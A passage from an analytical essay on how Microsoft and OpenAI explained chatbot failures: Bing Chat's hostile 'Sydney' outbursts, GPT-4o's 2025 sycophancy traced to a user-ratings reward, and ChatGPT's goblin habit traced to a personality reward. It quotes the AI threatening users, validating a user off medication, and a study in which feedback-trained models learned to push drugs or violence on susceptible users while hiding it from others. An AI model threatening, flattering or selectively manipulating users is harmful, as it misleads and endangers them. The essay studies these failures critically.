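A limit on turns per session can also reduce the number of sessions with outbursts without making any single reply safer. If each of the bot's replies had a 1 percent chance of being an outburst, regardless of how long the conversation had run, a session of 5 turns would have about a 5 percent chance of containing one, and a session of 50 turns would have about a 40 percent chance. Long sessions would look more dangerous than short ones even though length had no effect on the model.

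Strange answers can also cause long sessions. People tend to keep typing when the bot tells them that their phone has a virus because it shows the right year, whereas a sensible answer about a film gives them little reason to continue. Journalists and hobbyists looking for the bot's weaknesses also have long conversations, so the longest sessions would contain many quarrels and provocations even if length had no effect on the model.

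Microsoft could have separated these possibilities by comparing the rate of bad replies at the third turn with the rate at the thirtieth, or by starting a new session with a question that had produced an outburst late in an earlier one. It published no such comparison.

Microsoft also made other changes at about the same time. Shaw mentioned an update on the Thursday before the limit that was meant to improve long conversations. Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that by 24 February Bing was answering questions about its feelings or about Sydney with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Such refusals restrict the subject of a conversation, whatever its length. They suggest that Microsoft had noticed that some topics provoked outbursts, though it had not listed this among the causes. If the outbursts became rarer after that week,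 outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

### What later research found about long conversations

Microsoft's explanation was still plausible, and later research has made it more plausible. At each turn, the model continues the text of the conversation so far. As that text grows, the developer's instructions make up a smaller part of it and the bot's own earlier replies a larger part. If the bot has already produced three indignant replies, the model has those as examples to continue from.

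Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how well chatbots keep to a system prompt as a conversation goes on. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model from Meta, both from around the same time as Bing Chat, drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds. That is earlier than the fifteen questions Microsoft cited, but close to the point where Bing Chat's argument with a user over what year it was turned nasty.

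The largest measurement concerns competence. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and gave fifteen models one piece per turn. On average, the models performed 39 percent worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. They lost only a little ability but became much less reliable. They guessed at an answer too early, relied on the guess, and did not recover when later information contradicted it.

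The argument about the year looks very much like the pattern in the study by Laban and colleagues. The bot made its mistake about the film early and defended it for the rest of the conversation. But Laban and colleagues saw the problem in conversations of only two turns, so spreading information over turns and guessing wrong early matter more than length. They also measured mistakes in tasks, which don't by themselves explain why a bot would threaten someone.

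Research on persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual character, more closely matches what happened with Sydney. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in three open models that corresponds to their normal role as a helpful assistant, and tracked it through simulated conversations. The models stayed in that role when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature. As the models drifted, strange or harmful replies became more likely.

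Most of the Bing conversations were about the bot itself, including its rules, its memory and its hidden self. Even the user who wanted to see *Avatar* eventually told the bot it was new and asked why it sounded aggressive. The subject of a conversation may have mattered at least as much as its length, and long conversations may simply have given people time to start talking about the bot. This is an inference from later, different models, since researchers outside Microsoft never had access to the one behind Sydney.

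In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened, but it had little to gain from the admission, which makes it more credible. The admission also shows that long conversations were still a problem for a leading developer two and a half years after Sydney.

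### The complaint from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". When Microsoft raised the limit, it similarly wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions. This was a reason to test the bot on the public, but Microsoft had already been testing a chatbot that way in India and elsewhere, and at least one person there had complained.

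On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta reported on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the bot, it replied, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) highlights another passage, "I am perfect and superior." The forum is now offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

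The thread also contains an exchange dated 5 December in which the bot claimed that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter, although Elon Musk had bought the company. According to Al-Sibai in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, the bot accused the user of spreading disinformation when the user objected. The argument about *Avatar* two months later was almost the same, with the bot again relying on outdated information and treating a correction as an attack.

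Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify the transcripts, but the transcripts' dates are good evidence that they are genuine. Someone forging them in November would have had to predict a style that nobody outside the tests had heard of.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, including Bing, tweeted in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero" complaints of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed a few, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. In a longer version of the tweet, which appears in the discussion under the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he adds that the team had been concentrating on accuracy, responsible AI ("RAI") issues and security.

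His first claim was wrong, but the evidence doesn't show that he knew it. The support representative who answered Gupta wasn't sure what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue. Microsoft receives a great many forum posts, and this one may well have gone no further than her. Microsoft therefore seems to have left the complaint out of its explanation because it was careless about feedback, which was still a failing, since the test was meant to collect feedback.

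Microsoft disclosed the Indian tests in the week of the launch, but left out what users there had experienced. In an Associated Press interview, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, called Sydney an early prototype that Microsoft had tried in India and other smaller markets. A reader quoted the interview in the comments on an article by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. Semafor also criticized Microsoft for not revealing the tests at first, which isn't quite fair given the interview.

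### Which model Microsoft tested in India

The complaint matters more if the bot in India ran on the same model as the one released in February. Microsoft told the press that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Readers could easily conclude that Gupta had argued with an obsolete predecessor of Bing Chat. Parakhin wrote that Microsoft had gradually moved the system from a model called Turing-Megatron to the best model OpenAI had produced.

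In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The NZ Herald reports that he had heard the test went ahead without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review new models. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which also describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker.

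These sources don't establish which version Gupta used that November. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had a complaint about essentially the same model ten weeks before the launch. Either way, "based on earlier models" left out the most relevant fact about the Indian tests. Microsoft as a company knew which models it had run, and the phrase made the complaint look less important than it may have been. That comes close to a convenient omission, though the spokesperson who wrote it may not have known about GPT-4.

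Microsoft said in a 2023 policy document that the two companies had used the safety board's review process for several advanced models, including GPT-4. This may be accurate, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test or for a different release.

### OpenAI's reported warning

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing OpenAI's technology into Bing without more training. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

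If the report is right, the warning is the most serious omission from Microsoft's explanation, because it came from the company that had built the model and described roughly the failure that occurred. Microsoft also gained from launching when it did. Engadget mentions an early 15 percent rise in search traffic and 750,000 downloads of the Bing app in the first week. By naming only long sessions and provocative users, Microsoft kept the discussion on how people were using the product rather than on whether the company should have delayed the launch.

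The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the two companies' relationship, which was strained by then. People at OpenAI had an interest in saying that Microsoft had ignored their advice. The Journal's account doesn't show who at Microsoft received the warning or how specific it was, and advice to train a model more is common before a launch. The warning is credible, but it will remain unproven until one of the companies releases the correspondence.

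### Theories about the training

Microsoft's posts about the outbursts don't explain how the company and OpenAI had trained the model. This matters because ChatGPT, also built by OpenAI, had been open to the public since November 2022 without producing anything like the same behavior. Users argued with ChatGPT, provoked it and had long sessions with it too, so something other than the users must have been different.

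Willison suspected that the difference was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT and in which the scores come from people's judgments of the answers. The long list of rules that von Hagen extracted made Willison wonder whether Microsoft had skipped this stage and instead told the model in writing how to behave. He remarked that Sydney's answers certainly followed the rule that they should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".

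A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed a fuller version of this theory, in which Microsoft took GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished training it and hurriedly adjusted it on sample dialogues. These perhaps included chitchat from Microsoft's older bots, which would explain all the emojis. The commenter had also read a transcript of the launch presentation by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for such models, and found no mention of the human-feedback training used for ChatGPT. The commenter later declared the theory confirmed, citing the Journal's report. But that report says only that OpenAI wanted more training, which the model could have needed even if it had already had some human feedback.

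Others in the discussion suggested that Microsoft might have trained the bot to play a livelier character and chosen its personality badly. The post itself raised the possibility that such behavior is harder to train out of larger models. Several people blamed the system prompt's rules against manipulation for the bot's suspicion of users, while the commenter who favored the rushed-training theory doubted that the leaked rules were fully authentic. These are all guesses, and more than one could be true. They are also compatible with an effect from long sessions, since a half-trained model might have stopped keeping to its role precisely when sessions ran long.

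Microsoft had a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because OpenAI's methods were valuable and not Microsoft's to publish. But it could have disclosed whether the model had gone through the same kind of training as ChatGPT, which would not have helped competitors. Users would then have known whether the five-turn limit was compensating for a temporary fault or for a model that was not ready for release.

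## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and the reward from user ratings

OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's flattery was mostly about training, unlike Microsoft's account of Bing Chat. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

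OpenAI published two posts about the episode in the same week. In the second, an unusually frank post dated 2 May, the company admitted that it had launched the update despite misgivings among some of its own testers. The AI researcher Lambert (2025) predicted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that people would cite the second post as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides to release a model.

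### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, staff spent the next two days monitoring how people used the update, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

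Some of the flattery was funny. In an exchange that Willison reproduced, a Reddit user described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift, and ChatGPT replied that the idea was "not just smart — it's genius". Another user mockingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT said it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

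Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this could raise safety concerns.

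### Three explanations in one week

Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, gave the earliest explanation. He wrote on X that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that it had since "found an antidote".

Willison asked whether anyone had saved the system prompt from before and after the change, and someone well known for extracting hidden prompts had both. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", which the new one replaced with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison first thought the old wording had caused the flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that it hadn't, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

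The new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. It could reduce the flattery even if it came from training, much as Microsoft's turn limit could reduce Bing Chat's outbursts whatever their cause. The mistaken explanation outlasted the prompt, and three months later Georgetown Law still listed McLaughlin's remark among the evidence without mentioning the correction.

After the prompt, OpenAI's engineers turned to the training, and the company gave a different explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two posts. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't say what it had changed in the training or mention any testers.

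The post of 2 May is much more specific, and also more cautious than most summaries of it. OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called all of this an "early assessment".

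The popular explanation is that user ratings caused the flattery. For example, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, says OpenAI attributed the problem to introducing the ratings signal.

Other people at OpenAI encouraged that reading. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behavior, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated their feedback. OpenAI could fix the problem by removing the ratings if they alone were at fault, but this might leave some of the flattery if several changes combined to produce it.

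The two posts also differ on how new the use of user ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way, such as choosing between finished versions, but it didn't explain the difference.

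### How one more score can make flattery win

OpenAI published none of its scores or weights, so the numbers in this example are invented and purely illustrative. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and during training the model writes two answers. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on a signal that predicts users' ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

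- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, which means when the ratings carry more than about 29 percent of the weight.

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candor |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | Candor |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattery |

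The primary signal scores the candid answer higher in every row, but it counts for less as the weight on ratings grows. This is what OpenAI meant by weakening the signal's influence.

In the same example, two changes can together make the flattering answer win, even though neither would alone. Suppose fresher data makes the flattering answer better informed, raising its primary score from 0.6 to 0.7. Without ratings, the candid answer still wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With a 20 percent weight on ratings and the old data, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72.

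This makes OpenAI's account plausible, but the company didn't publish evidence that it is correct. It wrote that engineers often test adjustments separately before combining them, and that each of these changes had looked beneficial. But none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, so one of the changes could have produced the flattery by itself and still have looked beneficial. OpenAI could have settled this by retraining the model without the ratings signal, or by measuring flattery in versions with only one of the changes. If it did either, it hasn't released the results.

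Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition under which training on a score makes a model more sycophantic. When the training is mild, the change in how often the model endorses a user's false belief is approximately

*β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *gap*

where *β* is how hard the developer trains against the score, *p* is the share of answers that endorsed the belief before training, and *gap* is the average score of the endorsing answers minus that of the others. If endorsing answers score higher on average, sycophancy grows. With heavier training the average no longer settles it, because a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest.

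Because of the middle term, the reward's effect depends on how often the model already endorses the false belief. The term is 0.25 for a model that endorses it half the time and about 0.02 for one that does so once in fifty answers, so the same reward changes the first model about thirteen times as much as the second. If the previous version of GPT-4o already tended to flatter, a ratings signal could have amplified that tendency considerably.

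Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this predictor had proved too easy to exploit. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always increases the simplest one. He also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since people click thumbs-down mostly out of frustration.

### What experiments show about training on approval

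Researchers had suspected for years that human approval was a source of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user questioned its answers.

They then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. All else being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

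In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, along with two others, to separate sycophancy from agreement with users who are right. In that dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, with the rest tied. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user had a valid point.

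Chatbot Arena, their third dataset, is the closest to ChatGPT's ratings because it consists of votes by ordinary users of a public website. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim there, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In the five-country dataset, it was more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. The result evidently depends on who does the judging. Lambert quotes a similar point from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users who give a thumbs-up in ChatGPT are always rating answers to their own prompts.

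Even if people prefer flattery, training on their preferences may not produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues found mixed results. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased toward work that the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the scoring system from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

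*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to what OpenAI did in April 2025. The researchers trained a small Meta model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. The model had behaved well almost all the time before this training. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or commit violence, because users who wanted encouragement rated it highly. In one version of the experiment, only 2 percent of users rated such encouragement highly, and the model learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else.

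Harm of this kind is hard to see in an average, especially when the people it affects give high ratings. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so their experiment shows what such training can do, not how often it does so with real people. The April update also differed from the experiment in that ChatGPT flattered many people who didn't want it and who complained at once.

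Later evidence suggests that memory played a larger role than OpenAI described. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without a user profile placed directly before them. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when that person was not the current user. Long neutral text slightly reduced it. They didn't test ChatGPT's memory feature as it worked in April 2025, but their result makes it more likely that memory contributed to the flattery.

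### What OpenAI admitted about the launch

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to try the model, and then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. The April update's automated test results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

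OpenAI wrote in its second post that it then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on those subjective impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it called "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy was explicitly discouraged in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that it had overruled a warning, which few developers volunteer.

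The A/B test had little chance of catching the fault, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well at both stages.

A test designed for sycophancy might have done better, and such tests already existed. Anthropic developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Sharma and colleagues published theirs in 2023 after using it on OpenAI's GPT-4. But an existing test might not have been enough. Williams and colleagues ran two of the published sycophancy tests on their manipulative models and often found no change. One of the published tests compares a model's feedback on a poem or argument when the user claims to like it with its feedback when the user doesn't, so a model that praised everything lavishly could pass.

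OpenAI didn't say who made the decision. In a brief, Georgetown Law asked who was accountable for authorizing the release and what the company knew about sycophancy beforehand. The brief also notes that the launch came in a year when OpenAI had dissolved one of its safety teams and, according to the Financial Times, sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. These changes might explain why nobody had finished a sycophancy test, but the brief doesn't connect any particular cut or departure to its absence.

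### What The New York Times found

In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an account that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

According to the investigation, engineers created many candidate versions of the update and chose a handful for A/B testing. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then his product team treated the share of people who returned each day or week as an important measure of success.

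OpenAI's post contains only part of this. The company listed "usage patterns" among the things that its A/B tests usually measure, but when it explained this decision, it wrote only that the users who tried the model had liked it. A reader would think of thumbs-up clicks and would not learn that the version also brought people back more often. If the four employees are right, OpenAI knew this and had some reason to leave it out, because misreading a survey sounds more innocent than choosing a product partly because it kept users coming back. Still, OpenAI did mention usage patterns in general terms, so it is hard to call the omission concealment.

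The accounts of the testers' warning conflict more sharply. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

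The article doesn't date the channel, and the messages aren't public, but the order of events implies that the channel existed before the launch. If so, staff had identified the fault by name, and OpenAI's "slightly off" understates what they had noticed. The company's sentence might still be literally accurate if the channel didn't count as part of formal testing. Even then, the vaguer wording would come close to a convenient omission, because overruling a vague feeling is easier to excuse than overruling a correct diagnosis.

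The Times agreed with the popular explanation that user ratings caused the flattery. It reported that teams at OpenAI examined HH after the rollback and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. This report implicates the ratings more strongly than OpenAI's cautious wording does, but it gives outsiders no more data to check.

Before the investigation appeared, Lambert had argued that the episode was "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error", not a scheme to hook users. He was disagreeing with well-respected people in his field, who believed that OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the backlash. People who trained models' behavior at several companies had told him that they did not think about retaining users at all. They may well have been right about their own work. But according to the Times,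 OpenAI's product team did care about retention, and its measurements influenced which version the company released. OpenAI could therefore have chosen the flattering version even if no one had set out to build one.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described it in the first post as having "more balanced behavior". But on X Altman blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because the March update had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it didn't want to lose.

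GG, the restored version, was probably more balanced than HH, so the phrase was true as a comparison, but it left out that GG had a milder form of the same fault. Altman's remark shows that the company knew this, and keeping the March improvements was a clear gain. Of all the omissions from OpenAI's posts, this one can most fairly be called convenient. The only point in the company's favor is that Altman had made the remark in public.

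GG also complicates OpenAI's explanation. The company wrote that the April update introduced the reward signal based on user ratings. If ChatGPT was already too flattering in March, that signal can't have started the problem, although it may have made it much worse. The Times found other signs from March, when Altman and his colleagues received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. OpenAI may have chosen earlier versions by user ratings and how often people came back too, which could explain the earlier flattery. Nothing the company has published confirms this or rules it out.

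Problems continued after the rollback. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described the chatbot as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The article doesn't establish which version of the model each person was using, and factors other than flattery may also have contributed. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

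### Which promised reforms OpenAI carried out

In the two posts, OpenAI promised, among other things, to test for sycophancy, be able to block a launch because of a model's behavior, give more weight to testers' impressions, let users choose among personalities, and announce updates more fully.

The clearest evidence is for the sycophancy test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site of test results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5 and two versions of GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, scores of 5.2 and 4. A companion page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists a fall in prevalence of 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The figures seem to be OpenAI's own, since nobody else could have run an A/B test on ChatGPT's users. They suggest that the company built the test and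 that its next model did much better on it.

According to the Times, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced new sets of test questions, including one on emotional reliance. The company reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

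Other developers haven't solved sycophancy either. In 2026 Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of them overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison quotes. Anthropic used its own automatic classifier, so these percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's scores.

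OpenAI also kept its promise about personalities, and users could soon choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" ChatGPT. This partly reversed the move away from flattery. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, many people disliked GPT-5 because it didn't behave like the GPT-4o they had grown attached to. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October, according to the same audit, Altman promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

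OpenAI's more important promises are harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether testers' doubts now stop a launch, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. A test for sycophancy also doesn't protect against other behaviors that rewards can teach. In 2026, a different reward taught ChatGPT to keep mentioning goblins.

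In its first post, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it never promised to stop training on ratings. By August, it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't say whether ratings were still part of the training or how much they counted.

### Return visits and "healthy engagement"

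In the same August post, OpenAI wrote that it didn't aim to hold people's attention and that people spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. It also said that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times in November that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

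This defense is partly reasonable. People do return to tools that help them, and a developer that ignored return visits would miss an obvious sign of a bad product. But people also return to tools that flatter them or keep them company, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. HH had a higher return rate even though it was the worse model.

OpenAI had another reason for caution, from a month-long study of 981 daily ChatGPT users that it ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, frequent use was poor evidence that a person was doing well.

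Return visits still mattered to OpenAI after the April update. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, which included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

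## ChatGPT's goblins in 2026 and the reward for a playful style

Readers had to take OpenAI's explanation of the flattery largely on trust, but when the company explained a much sillier habit a year later, it published figures for most of the steps. From November 2025, successive ChatGPT models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, whatever the user had asked about. One user reported a reply that called ovens "filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

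OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal used to train an optional personality called "Nerdy". A developer has shown a cause, not just named it, when it publishes a comparison that would have come out differently if the cause were wrong. OpenAI published several such comparisons, some stronger than others.

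### From a complaint to a reward signal

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI wrote that the prevalence of goblins "did not look especially alarming" at the time. A before-and-after comparison like this is weak evidence of a cause, since a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

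With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger jump in mentions of goblins, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in one personality, Nerdy. Its system prompt instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

Suppose that 1,000 responses contained three goblins. Two would be among the 25 Nerdy responses and one among the other 975. The ratio of the two rates is

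(2 / 25) ÷ (1 / 975) = 78

so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to contribute a goblin.

OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly, but the figure is still a correlation. Users chose Nerdy themselves, and those who did may have talked about fantasy games more than most. The Nerdy prompt also encourages whimsy, so even a model with no special training might have produced more goblins under it.

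OpenAI then looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task is an improvement because it removes differences in what users asked. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it examined or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. Flipping a coin 21 times would give 16 or more heads only about once in 75 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI chose this reward because it looked unusual.

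Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their reward scores. OpenAI did not report testing this, though it could have done so without retraining by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again.

The closest thing to an experiment compared samples from the model during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As goblins and gremlins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 10 percent to 20 percent, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. This shows that goblins and gremlins were also becoming more common outside the Nerdy personality. But the comparison varied the prompt and not the reward, so anything else in the training that encouraged goblins both with and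 without the prompt would have produced the same pattern.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterward. Nerdy had accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so removing it would have reduced them however the model had learned the habit.

### How a habit can spread from one personality to the rest

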